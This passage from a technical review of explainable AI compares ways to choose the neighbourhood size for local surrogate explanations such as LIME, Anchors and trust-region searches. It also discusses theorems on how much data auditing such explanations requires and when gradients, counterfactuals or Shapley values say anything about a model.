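When Poyiadzi and colleagues used decision trees of unlimited depth on another artificial dataset, the trees became simpler as the radius shrank and still fitted well. A small region is therefore better for both simplicity and fidelity. But a surrogate that covers almost nothing is of little use, so they prefer the surrogate with more coverage when two are equally simple and accurate.

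### Choosing the width by the fit

*OptiLIME* applies this preference to LIME. The user sets a target for R², and the program searches for the largest kernel width that reaches it. In the case study, the target was 0.9, and the program tried 10 random widths, then 30 more in the most promising range. The program also reports the two stability indices at the chosen width.

The model explained in the case study predicts the risk of death over 20 years from 79 features of 14,407 people. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. The younger person needed a narrower kernel to reach the target and got a less stable explanation. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

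The method assumes that R² falls steadily as the kernel widens. This held for every point in a one-feature example, but it does not hold for the cubic under LIME's weighting. With a target R² of 0.9, only one width fits, and it gives a slope of −0.71. With a target of 0.3, two widths fit exactly. The slope is −0.35 at σ = 0.75 and +1.15 at σ = 2.25. A target this low is plausible, since LIME's average R² on the California house prices was also 0.30.

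Gaudel and colleagues, who introduced *s-LIME* in 2022, observed that LIME's fit can collapse when the kernel is narrow. This looks like the opposite of the *OptiLIME* result, at least partly because *OptiLIME* removes LIME's penalty on large coefficients, which dominates the fit when the weights are tiny. Gaudel and colleagues instead change the sampling. For tables, their program adds bell-shaped noise of width σ to the instance and weights all points equally. For images, it fades each patch partly towards black instead of removing it, and σ limits how much it fades.

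Gaudel and colleagues then choose the σ with the highest R². The table shows some of their results, averaged over test instances, with the best σ for each method.

| Dataset and model | R² of s-LIME | R² of LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Criminal reoffending, neural network | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Brightness of stars over time, neural network | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 |
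| Criminal reoffending, random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The advantage nearly disappears for random forests, whose output is flat between steps. The method also cannot explain text, because words cannot be partly deleted. For three instances from the star data, the best σ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02, so a single width would have suited at most one.

In models whose important features were known, the σ with the highest R² also tended to identify those features best, which supports using R² to choose σ. But for a smooth model, R² approaches 1 as the neighbourhood shrinks, so maximising it can make the neighbourhood too small to be useful. *LEMON* (2026), unrelated to the 2023 sampling method of the same name, explains models that combine several kinds of data. It chooses how much each kind counts towards distance by the R² on held-out samples, and avoids very small neighbourhoods by subtracting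 a penalty if too few samples carry most of the weight. The user must set the minimum number of samples and the size of the penalty.

A high average fit can also hide a poor fit close to x. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) shows that if we divide a neighbourhood into parts, the overall squared error is

overall error = sum over the parts of (share of test points in the part) · (average error in the part)

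Only about one in 8,200 points drawn uniformly from a 13-dimensional ball centred on x falls within half the radius of x. A surrogate could be badly wrong in that inner region without noticeably changing the overall error. The paper therefore recommends measuring the error at x, in separate regions and over the whole neighbourhood.

### Letting the model's trends set the region

Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, in *MASALA* (2024), do without a kernel width. Their program finds the stretches over which the model's predictions follow a straight line:

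1. For every feature, it plots the model's predictions for the training data against that feature.
2. It groups points that have similar values, similar local slopes and a similar number of points nearby. It merges groups that are too small.
3. To explain x, it takes the training examples that share a group with x on every feature, and fits a linear surrogate to them.

They compared the method with LIME and with CHILLI, their earlier variant of LIME, which generates neighbours that resemble the training data. They used two models, one that predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines and one that predicted the air temperature at Heathrow. The error in the table is the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the model's at the instance being explained, averaged over 20 instances. Consistency is 1 if repeated runs agree exactly.

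| Method (kernel width) | Error, engines | Error, temperature | Consistency, engines | Consistency, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (0.1) | 70.84 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| LIME (1.0) | 66.95 | 4.66 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| CHILLI (0.1) | 66.28 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| CHILLI (1.0) | 60.53 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| MASALA | 35.94 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MASALA has by far the lowest error on the engine data, but LIME's narrowest kernel has a lower error on the temperature data. This error is a weak test of an explanation, since a surrogate that always returned f(x) would have zero error. MASALA's explanations are perfectly consistent because its grouping is fixed, as in DLIME.

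The grouping can also miss interactions because it is based on one feature at a time. If f is the product of two independent features spread evenly around zero, its predictions show no slope against either feature. The program then can't use the local slopes to separate regions where a feature raises the output from regions where it lowers it.

To calculate the local slopes, the program needs a distance that defines which points are nearby. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that this distance resembles a kernel width. They argue that the explanation depends on it much less than on a kernel width, but report no experiment that varies the distance. The method also needs the training data.

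Statisticians have a similar rule that could work with queries alone. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026), a paper on estimating functions from data, notes that the best neighbourhood size depends on how smooth the function is, which nobody knows in advance. The rule is to compare estimates from neighbourhoods of different sizes and stop when they differ by more than random error would explain.

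Applied to an explanation, the rule would widen the neighbourhood until the slopes change noticeably, but what counts as noticeable depends on the number of queries. For the cubic with fine steps, the slope changes by 3s² at width s, and the random error is roughly 0.1/(s√n) with n queries. Allowing a change of twice the random error gives a width of 0.13 with 1,000 queries and 0.06 with 100,000. Shrinking the neighbourhood as queries increase suits someone who wants the best estimate of the slope at x, but someone who wants to know the effect of a particular change has no reason to do so.

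### The largest box on which an explanation holds

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, start from a finished explanation and ask how far it remains valid. They measure the quality of a surrogate g at a point z as

quality(z) = 1 − |f(z) − g(z)|

The user sets a threshold θ. The program looks for the largest w such that the quality is at least θ at every point whose features all lie within w of their values in x. These points form a box around x, and w is its half-width. The search needs only queries:

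1. The program tests a first box by querying points inside it.
2. If all the points meet the threshold, the box passes and the program tries a larger one. It doubles w, or goes halfway to the upper limit if an earlier failure has set one.
3. If a point falls below the threshold, the box fails. The program sets an upper limit based on that point and tries a box halfway between the last one that passed and the limit.
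4. After a fixed number of boxes, ten in the experiments, it returns the largest that passed.

When a box passes, the program does not search its interior again. It queries only the layer between that box and the next.

Take the line fitted by hand for the loan applicant, and suppose the score changes evenly between the five incomes. With θ = 0.95, the line may be off by at most 0.05. In steps of €2,000, the search would go like this:

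| Half-width tried | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | passes |
| 2 | fails, because the line is off by 0.12 at €26,000 |
| 1.5 | fails |
| 1.25 | passes |
| 1.375 | passes |
| 1.44 | fails |
| 1.41 | passes |

The explanation therefore holds for incomes within about €2,800 of the applicant's.

The program can choose its query points in three ways. The first draws them evenly from the layer. The second draws a few centres and samples around each, then repeats this with more centres and fewer points per centre. The third is an adaptive version that drops half of the centres after each round and keeps those near the lowest quality found so far, so it makes more queries where a failure is likely.

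### What the guarantee covers

No finite number of queries can check every point in a box, so the guarantee is a probability. Suppose the quality at the worst point of a region is below θ by at least ε. Let F be the share of the region in which the quality is within ε of that minimum. An evenly drawn point misses this share with probability 1 − F, and Q independent points all miss it with probability (1 − F)^Q. Hence

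probability of wrongly passing the region ≤ exp(−Q · F)

With 1,000 queries and F = 1%, this is about 0.00005. With F = 0.001%, it is 0.99, so the guarantee is almost useless. A pocket that spans a tenth of the box's width along each of ten features fills one ten-billionth of the box's volume, and 10,000 points drawn uniformly at random would almost certainly miss it.

The user doesn't know F, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the quality of the sampled points, but this estimate can't account for a pocket that all of those points missed. If the user knows a limit on how fast f can change, the program can certify a small box without any queries, but the fully agnostic setting doesn't assume that knowledge.

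Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the search on an artificial model with d features, for which the correct half-width is 1/d. With 10,000 queries per box, the three versions of the search found half-widths between 0.100 and 0.117 for 10 features, and about 0.01 for 100 features.

Sampling alone cannot explain how good the second result is. In this test, a box that is slightly too wide violates the threshold only near two opposite corners. With 100 features and a half-width of 0.015, a point drawn uniformly from the box would reveal the error only if it were more than eleven standard deviations from the average.

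The likely explanation is how the program sets the upper limit after a failure. A failing point rules out only boxes wide enough to contain it, so the limit should be its largest distance from x along any feature. The program instead uses the smallest distance that exceeds the last passing half-width. If the first box has a half-width of 1, the smallest of 100 random distances averages 1/101, which happens to be close to the right answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that using the largest or average distance gives boxes that are too wide when there are many features.

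Using the smallest distance can also make the box much too narrow. Suppose an explanation fails only for incomes more than 10 steps from the applicant's, and the failing point's debt is only 0.1 steps from the applicant's. If no box has passed yet, the program limits the search to 0.1 steps in both features.

A test on real data used a model trained on applications for home-equity credit. LIME's explanations typically held in larger boxes than SHAP's, but for one applicant LIME's surrogate missed the threshold even at x, so that explanation had no box. Explanations of other applicants inside a box shared 85% of their five most important features with the original explanation, compared with 77% for applicants outside. This suggests that the boxes identify similar cases, though the difference is modest.

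Most of these experiments used θ = 0.75, which allows the surrogate to be off by 0.25. The surrogate could then score someone at 0.65 when the model scores them at 0.40, which would reverse the bank's decision. For the loan applicant, lowering θ from 0.95 to 0.75 extends the range from €2,800 to about €6,000, if the scores stay flat beyond the five incomes.

### The widest rule that keeps its precision

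Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, describes the region in words. An anchor is a list of conditions that x meets and that nearly always lead the model to the same class. An early version, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), gives the example of the condition that a person has at most a high-school education. Two measures describe a rule:

- **Precision** is the share of sampled inputs meeting the conditions that f puts in the same class as x.
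- **Coverage** is the share of all sampled inputs that meet the conditions.

*MAnchors* (2025) states the program's objective as finding the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with probability 1 − δ. The program estimates precision by querying the model. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default implementation requires a precision of 0.95 and looks for the shortest rule instead, because shorter rules tend to have larger coverage.

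In a health-records example from *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021), a rule with a single condition led to a prediction of death with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22. Such a rule is easier to interpret than a kernel width because a reader can check whether it applies to another patient.

But both shares depend on how the program samples. Suppose it varies the two features independently for the lender that accepts anyone with €1,000 of extra savings or two extra quarters in the job. The precision of the rule "less than €1,000 of extra savings" is then the share of sampled people with less than two extra quarters. For the same model and applicant, the rule passes on its own if that share is 97%, so the explanation omits time in the job, but it fails if the share is 80%, so the program has to add the second condition.

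For text, the program needs only queries to the model, because it samples by changing the instance's other words while keeping those in the anchor. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) points out that with this sampling, the shortest anchor has the most coverage. For tables, someone has to supply a distribution to sample from.

Precision is also an average, whereas the box search looks for the worst point. A rule with a precision of 0.95 can be wrong for 5% of the sampled inputs, and these may include the ones most similar to x.

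### Keeping the region and changing the surrogate

If a line fits a region badly, the explainer can also keep the region and use a more complex surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* proposes HF-LIME, which builds the surrogate from hinge functions such as max(0, z − t). This function is zero up to t and rises linearly after it. For example, no single line can match |z|, but the sum of two hinges, max(0, z) + max(0, −z), equals it exactly.

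On five datasets with three models each, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON (2023). But its error was higher than LEMON's for a neural network on the breast cancer data at LIME's default width (0.287 against 0.228). HF-LIME's error also still depends on the width. For the random forest on the wine data, it rose from 0.005 at a width of 0.1 to 0.065 at the default width of 2.7.

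Reducing the explanation to one number per feature loses information. HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature. If it adds them, a feature with a constant slope of 1 can get a total of zero, because z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z) and the coefficients 1 and −1 cancel.

The neural decision trees of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also give a curved surrogate, because their splits are smooth. The method starts from an ordinary decision tree, smooths its splits and adjusts them to match f more closely. The neural tree had a higher R² than a linear surrogate on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate reached 0.865 and the neural tree 0.713. A more flexible surrogate can therefore fit worse, perhaps because it is harder to train on a limited sample.

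Once the user has chosen how to sample, both methods need only queries. They make a wide neighbourhood more usable, but don't determine how wide it should be.

### Regions that share important features

Amoukou and Brunel group cases by which features matter for them, even if the cases themselves are far apart. Their method, R-LOCO, needs a dataset with the model's predictions but no further queries:

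1. The program trains one model to reproduce the predictions from all features, and another for each feature left out.
2. For each case, it records how much the error grows when each feature is missing.
3. It clusters cases with similar records, and gives every case in a cluster the cluster's average as its explanation.

They tested it on models for which they already knew the locally important features. In the simplest, the model from their discussion of stability, the sixth feature determines which other features matter. The figures are the share of the important features that each method ranked at the top.

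| Model | R-LOCO | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line effects | 97% | 53% | 41% |
| Curved effects | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Interactions | 67% | 44% | 44% |

LIME's 53% probably results from sampling too widely. For anyone whose sixth feature is not close to zero, points drawn near x would all follow the same formula, and a linear surrogate would recover that formula's slopes exactly.

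R-LOCO replaces the neighbourhood's width with the settings of a clustering algorithm. Those settings mattered little for the straight-line model, where any number of clusters between 2 and 20 gave 96% to 98%. What is clustered can matter more. Suppose feature 2 raises the output when feature 1 is positive and lowers it equally when feature 1 is negative. The squared errors are the same in both cases, so clustering them cannot separate the two. Amoukou and Brunel show that also recording the direction of each error would solve this.

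### Showing several sizes

Poyiadzi and colleagues doubt that there is one right size and propose showing the surrogate over a range of radii. The user would see how the coefficients and the fit change, and could choose a simpler or a wider explanation. For the cubic, such a display might contain these figures:

| Radius | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1.3 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
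| 2 | 1.40 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 4.40 | 0.78 |

No single row shows both that a small increase in z lowers the output and that the trend reverses further out.

An explainer can produce the display with queries alone, but it needs more queries and gives the user more to read. With 20 features, each radius adds 20 coefficients. The user also has to choose the largest radius and the shape of the region, since widening a circle doesn't show what a different ratio between savings and employment would. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest replacing the ball with an ellipsoid whose proportions reflect the user's needs.

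### What the user still has to choose

One objection to all these rules is that they only move the arbitrary choice somewhere else:

| Rule | What the user or program must still set | What it needs besides queries |
|---|---|---|
| OptiLIME | target R² | training data for sampling |
| s-LIME | scale of each feature, smallest width allowed | nothing |
| MASALA | distance that defines nearby points | training data |
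| Box search | threshold θ, scale of each feature, number of queries | nothing |
| Anchors | precision, sampling distribution | for tables, a source of realistic values |
| R-LOCO | clustering method, measure of importance | a dataset with predictions |
| Range of radii | shape of the region, largest radius | nothing |

The objection is correct, but some of these settings are much easier to justify than a kernel width. The loan applicant's score is 0.40 and the bank's limit is 0.50, so a surrogate that is off by 0.10 or more could put the applicant on the wrong side of the limit. That is a reason to demand a quality above 0.90. A regulator could argue for a stricter figure and the bank could object, but they could not have that discussion about a width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly recommends that analysts state how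 they define the neighbourhood, how well the surrogate fits, and whether it is stable across random seeds.

A target for R² is harder to defend than a limit on the error, because R² depends on how much f varies in the region. If the scores near x all lie between 0.399 and 0.401, a line can be right to within 0.001 and still have an R² close to zero, so a program that required an R² of at least 0.9 would reject it.

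Stating a threshold also doesn't prevent a user from trying several and reporting the one that gives the most convenient explanation. To rule this out, the bank would have to fix the threshold before seeing the results, or show the results for several thresholds.

The scale of the features is the hardest setting to defend in this way. In the box search, a box drawn with time in the job measured in quarters and another with it measured in years can both meet the same threshold. Without data or a purpose, there is no basis for preferring one.

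## What a local explanation can establish when nothing is assumed about the model

Whichever rule sets the size of the neighbourhood, the explainer can compare the surrogate with the model at only a finite number of points. An applicant or regulator will usually want to rely on the explanation at other points too. Several recent theorems bear on how far they can do so. Some concern the data needed to check an explanation, and others concern what an explanation rules out about the model.

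### A region and a simple classifier

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region R that contains x, paired with a simple classifier g that should match f inside R. An anchor fits this definition directly, because its conditions describe a box in which g always gives the class of x. For a gradient, R is a small ball and g is linear, although gradient methods do not state the ball's radius. Shapley values do not fit, because it is unclear which region or classifier they describe.

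Two measures describe such a pair. Both depend on the data distribution, meaning the population of cases that the model receives:

local loss = the share of the cases in R that g and f put in different classes

local mass = the share of all cases that fall in R

In the example of the loan applicant on €30,000, suppose the score changes evenly between the five incomes in the hand calculation. The bank then accepts people from €31,000, while the fitted line reaches 0.50 at about €31,200. Let R contain all incomes within €2,000 of the applicant's. If incomes in the population are spread evenly between €10,000 and €50,000, the local mass is 10%. The local loss is 5%, because g is wrong only between €31,000 and about €31,200.

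Shrinking R to the single point x makes the local loss zero, but the explanation then only repeats the prediction. If R covers the whole space, g has to reproduce f everywhere, and anyone who had such a g could use it instead of f. Since neither extreme is useful and the best local mass in between is unclear, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat local mass as a property of an explanation, not as a score. They call the smallest local mass over all cases the explainer's locality, so a small value means very small regions.

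An explainer in the fully agnostic setting can calculate neither measure. It can learn from queries that g and f disagree between €31,000 and €31,200, but not how many people earn that much. If a large local employer pays most of the applicants in R €31,100, the local loss exceeds 50%, even though the model, the region and the surrogate are unchanged. The trust-region search has the same limitation, because it returns the width of a box and not the number of people inside.

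For any model, the explainer can estimate the share of R's volume on which g is wrong by querying the model at points drawn uniformly from R. But the applicants may be concentrated in the part where g is wrong.

### Three spheres

The trade-off between local fidelity and coverage can be severe. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which every linear explanation either fits badly or applies to almost nobody.

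The data lie on three spheres with the same centre, a third of the cases on each. The middle sphere has radius 1, the inner one is slightly smaller and the outer one slightly larger. The model puts the inner and outer spheres in one class and the middle sphere in the other. Take any point on the outer sphere, any ball that contains it and any linear g. For d features, with d at least 5, the theorem states that

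local loss ≥ 1/6, or local mass ≤ 3^(1−d)

With 20 features, the second limit is 3^(−19), which is less than one in a billion.

A very small ball contains points from the outer sphere only, so g can classify them all correctly, but the ball contains almost no data. A larger ball contains curved pieces of at least two spheres, and g's flat boundary cannot follow the curve between them. In most directions from the centre, the neighbouring points on two adjacent spheres lie on the same side of that boundary, so g misclassifies one of them.

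One step in the published proof uses 3^(1−d) as an upper limit for the share of a sphere within 60° of a given point, but the lemma it relies on gives a lower limit. For 20 features, the true share is about 1%, far above 3^(1−d). A direct calculation for 20 features still supports the theorem, because a flat boundary fails even on much smaller pieces of these spheres.

It fails because the spheres almost touch. The gap between the middle and outer spheres is 1/(3,584d²), which for 20 features is less than a millionth of the radius. If the outer sphere had a radius of 1.5 instead, a very large ball could cover a cap of it without touching the other two spheres, and g would make no errors inside that ball. The local mass would be about one in 6,000, which is still small but far larger than one in a billion. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore partly reflects a model that changes its answer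 over a tiny distance.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of images to be similarly local, because a map of the important pixels in one photograph is unlikely to classify another photograph correctly. This is plausible, but they do not measure the local mass of any real explanation. They consider anchors useful and checkable for tabular data with few features. An anchor's coverage equals its local mass when the sampling matches the population.

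### How much data a check requires

Suppose the bank publishes an explanation with every decision, and a group of applicants doubts them. The applicants can pool their cases, decisions and explanations, but they cannot submit new cases to the model. The fully agnostic explainer is in the reverse position, able to query the model but unable to see its data.

The group, or an auditor acting for it, chooses a threshold γ and estimates the share of cases whose local loss is at least γ. An average over all cases would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a simple procedure:

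1. The auditor splits the cases into two sets.
2. For each case in the first set, the auditor finds the cases in the second set that fall in its region R.
3. If there are enough of them, the auditor calculates the share that g puts in the wrong class.
4. The auditor reports the share of the checked explanations that exceed γ.

With 400 cases in a region, the auditor can estimate a local loss of 10% to within about 3 percentage points. If the local mass is 10%, the second set must contain about 4,000 cases. If it is 1%, the number rises to 40,000, and at 3^(−19) it rises to about 465 billion. In general, the number of cases that suffices is, apart from logarithms, proportional to

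1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

where λ is the locality, ε₁ is the relative tolerance around γ, and ε₂ is the tolerance for the reported share.

A cleverer auditor might pool weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this does not help much in the worst case. For any auditor and almost any continuous data distribution, some model and some explainer exist for which the auditor fails at least a third of the time unless the number of cases exceeds

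c₀ / (ε · λ^(1−c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. As ε shrinks, the exponent approaches 1, so the amount of data required grows roughly in inverse proportion to the locality. If ε = 0.01 and λ = 3^(−19), the auditor needs more than 8 million cases, using the constants from the proof.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the auditor. Let γ be 0.15, and suppose g outputs "accepted" throughout every region.

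- In situation A, g is wrong about 10% of the cases in half of the regions and about 30% in the other half. Half of the explanations exceed the threshold.
- In situation B, g is wrong about 20% of the cases in every region. All the explanations exceed it.

An auditor who has only one test case per region finds a 20% error rate in both situations and cannot tell them apart. Two test cases in the same region help a little, since both are wrong 5% of the time in A and 4% of the time in B. The proof uses longer lists of error rates, chosen so that the number of cases the auditor needs in the same region to see any difference grows as 1/ε. To get k cases into even one of about 1/λ regions, the auditor has to collect roughly λ^(−(1−1/k)) cases in total, which explains the exponent.

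Someone who knew the model completely would still need data. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate the average class in the region around each case, which determines the precision of an anchor. In the loan example, someone who knows that the bank accepts anyone who earns €31,000 or more still cannot say what share of people earning between €28,000 and €32,000 it accepts, because that depends on how many of them earn at least €31,000.

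Bressan and colleagues prove that when the model is known, one number determines whether the averages can be learned. It is the largest number of cases that can be chosen so that no case lies in another's region and each region contains a case of the opposite class. The sample needed grows roughly in proportion to this number, and if the number is infinite, no amount of data is enough for every distribution.

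If income is the only feature, each region extends €2,000 on either side and there is one threshold, the number is two. If the regions also limit five other features, each with room for ten separate positions, there are at least 100,000 separate regions along the threshold, and the share accepted can differ in each. When the model is unknown, there is also a second number, which measures how freely the class can vary between separate regions.

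### Which models an explanation rules out

An explanation could also be useful by narrowing down what the model might be. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* makes this precise with three sets of models:

- F contains every model that is possible given what the user already knows, such as all differentiable functions or all decision trees.
- F_predict contains the models in F that give the same output as f at x.
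- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the explanation received is also correct.

An explanation is informative if it restricts the model's possible outputs on other cases. More exactly, for some sample size, there must be a positive probability of drawing a random sample on which some model in F_predict gives a pattern of outputs that no model in F_explain can give.

An explanation can make F_explain smaller than F_predict and still tell the user nothing about other applicants. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, and learning that it is zero at x rules out trees that split exactly there. But each of those trees has a near-copy that the explanation does not rule out, with the split moved slightly to one side, and the two agree on almost every finite sample.

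A drawing shows why gradients are uninformative for differentiable models. Let model A give the score 0.40 at €30,000 and add 0.05 for each extra €1,000. Model B is identical except within €10 of €30,000, where it has a tiny wiggle:

```
 score
0.4005 |                                 *
       |                             A
       |                         A
       |                             B
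       |             B       A
0.4000 |         B       x       B
       |             A       B
       |     B
       |         A
       |     A
0.3995 | *
       +----------------------------------
         €29,990         €30,000         €30,010

         A, B: the two models    *: both    x: the applicant
```

The two scores never differ by more than 0.0003, but at the applicant's income the slope is +0.05 per €1,000 for A and −0.05 for B. Judged by the gradient alone, more income would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B.

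The general proof uses the same construction. Let f be the model that produced the explanation, and let g be any other differentiable model with the same output at x. For any random sample of cases, the proof takes these steps:

1. It draws a ball around x so small that no case in the sample lies inside. This is possible with probability 1 because no sampled case coincides exactly with x.
2. In the inner half of the ball, it replaces g with f.
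3. Between the inner half and the edge, it joins the two smoothly.

The new model has the same gradient as f at x and the same outputs as g on the whole sample, so knowing the gradient does not rule out any outputs that were possible before. Limiting the size of the gradient does not change this, because the slope can still change arbitrarily fast. In the drawing, B's slope goes from −0.05 to +0.13 within €8.

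Unlike the failure that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees, which may lie far from x, this conflict arises next to the applicant.

Other explanations leave a complex model similarly free:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if the user knows that the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, even with a bounded gradient | has a bounded gradient and bounded curvature |
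| Counterfactual without proof that it is the nearest | differentiable, continuous, or a tree of any depth | is a tree of limited depth, or is Lipschitz and the score at the counterfactual is reported |
| Shapley values | a tree of any depth | is a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | is a tree of limited depth |

A Lipschitz function's output can change only by a limited amount per unit of distance. The Shapley value results apply to the version that fills in missing features independently of the known ones. These values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with x. A random sample of continuous data contains no such cases. A deep tree can therefore give any outputs on the sample and adjust its output in a separate box to bring the average back to its original value.

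Two kinds of explanation are informative for trees of any depth. A counterfactual known to be the nearest shows that every closer point has the class of x. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 shows that every point in its box has the same class. But an explainer that can only query the model can't be certain it has found either. Growing Spheres may miss a closer counterfactual, and a box where every tested point has the same class may still contain untested points of the other class.

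The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, provided the anchors do not overlap. Collecting explanations from a thousand applicants would not help, because the change to the model used in the proof can be made in a thousand tiny regions as easily as in one.

### What a limit on the model adds

A limit on the curvature turns the gradient into a usable statement. If the slope can change by at most β per unit of distance, then

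|f(z) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · (z − x)| ≤ (β/2) · ‖z − x‖²

Suppose the applicant's score at €30,000 is 0.40, the slope there is 0.05 per €1,000, and the slope changes by at most 0.01 for each further €1,000. At €32,000, the score must lie between 0.48 and 0.52, so the bank could still accept or reject. At €33,000, the score must be at least 0.505, so the bank would accept. Without the limit on how much the slope can change, the slope at €30,000 would not support either conclusion.

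The explainer can also attach such a limit to the explanation instead of assuming it for every possible model. A gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius and a guaranteed limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Queries alone cannot provide this guarantee. The local Lipschitz estimate, for instance, is only the largest change that a search found, and most searches would miss B's wiggle.

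Knowing the model's form can help even more than knowing a limit on its curvature. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who knows that the model is a linear classifier and wants to know whether it uses a particular feature, such as a postcode. The auditor needs only one counterfactual, the nearest to x, because the change from x to that point is parallel to the model's coefficient vector. A feature that stays the same therefore has a coefficient of zero.

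The auditor can test pairs of inputs that differ only in postcode, without explanations or any knowledge of the model's form. If changing the postcode has an effect in 1% of such pairs, testing only about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding it. The test works for any model, but it can miss a rarer effect.

For trees, the positive results are weaker than they look. They rely on the tree having too few leaves to give arbitrary outputs on the sample. A tree of depth 10, for example, has at most 1,024 leaves. Every trained tree has a finite depth, so a user who knows the limit always gets an informative explanation in this sense. But if the limit is 40, the tree can have about a trillion leaves, more than any realistic sample would exhaust. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* leaves the question of how much information an explanation contains to future work.

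### Which results apply to LIME

None of the negative theorems is about LIME itself:

| Result | Proved for | Relevance to LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Three spheres | linear classifiers on balls | by analogy |
| Minimum data for a check | boxes in which g is constant, as with anchors | indirect |
| Data that suffice for a check | any region with a classifier | applies once someone states LIME's region |
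| Uninformative gradients | gradients and anything computed from them | only when the neighbourhood shrinks to a point |

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* lists LIME among the variants of gradients, which is accurate only in the limit as the neighbourhood shrinks. At ordinary widths, LIME's coefficients also depend on the model's outputs farther from x, so the gradient at x does not determine them.

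A similar argument probably works for LIME, though it would need its own proof. Someone could change a model's answers in tiny regions around any finite sample, then change the model elsewhere to offset the small effect on LIME's coefficients.

The claim that typical explanations are extremely local also does not hold for LIME's default settings for tabular data. The default kernel gives even distant points considerable weight, so any region that contains most of the weight contains most of the data. An auditor could easily find enough cases to check such an explanation. The more likely problem is that g fits f badly over such a large region.

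### How far the results matter in practice

One objection is that these are worst cases. A bank's model is unlikely to alternate between layers a millionth apart or to have a €10 wiggle at one applicant's income. When Yadav and colleagues used anchors to audit linear classifiers, they found that worst-case anchors add nothing to the predictions, but typical anchors considerably reduced the number of queries in experiments on standard datasets.

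The objection is strong against the three spheres, where the difficulty comes from the model. It is weaker against the results on informativeness, because they hold for every f in the set, including a straight line. The gradient of model A is uninformative to someone who knows only that the model is differentiable, because they cannot rule out model B. An auditor also cannot assume a typical case if the bank has an interest in making its explanations look good.

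However, informativeness requires certainty. A user who considers wiggles improbable can reasonably take a slope of +0.05 as evidence that a higher income helps, even though it proves nothing. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* suggests extending the framework to conclusions that hold with high probability. The requirement is lax about the size of the region, since an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around x.

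Real data may also vary in far fewer directions than they have features. If 20 features vary in only three independent directions, halving a region's radius leaves about an eighth of its mass, compared with about a millionth if all 20 vary independently. An auditor with data could then check much smaller regions than the three spheres suggest.

This helps less in the fully agnostic setting, because the directions the data follow are unknown. Data that vary in fewer directions can even make an explanation less informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that, for two features and models constant on each cell of a known grid, Shapley values are informative when the data fill the whole square. They become uninformative if all the data lie on the diagonal, as when gross and take-home pay move together exactly, and the model's average output is known to be zero. The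 values then depend on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur, and those outputs can change without affecting any real case.

A developer looking for faults does not need a guarantee. The explanation that pointed to "Posting" as a sign of atheism was useful because a developer could test it by deleting the word from other posts and querying the classifier again. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* accepts that explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. The negative results matter more when someone relies on an explanation without testing it further, as a refused applicant or a court might.

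A single query can still establish something without any assumption about the model. If the bank's model accepts an otherwise identical application with an income of €32,000, the applicant knows that this exact application would succeed as long as the bank keeps the same model. That may be all the applicant needs to know if they can raise their income to €32,000 without changing anything else. Such a counterfactual counts as uninformative under the theorem because, with continuous data, a random sample almost never contains that exact point.
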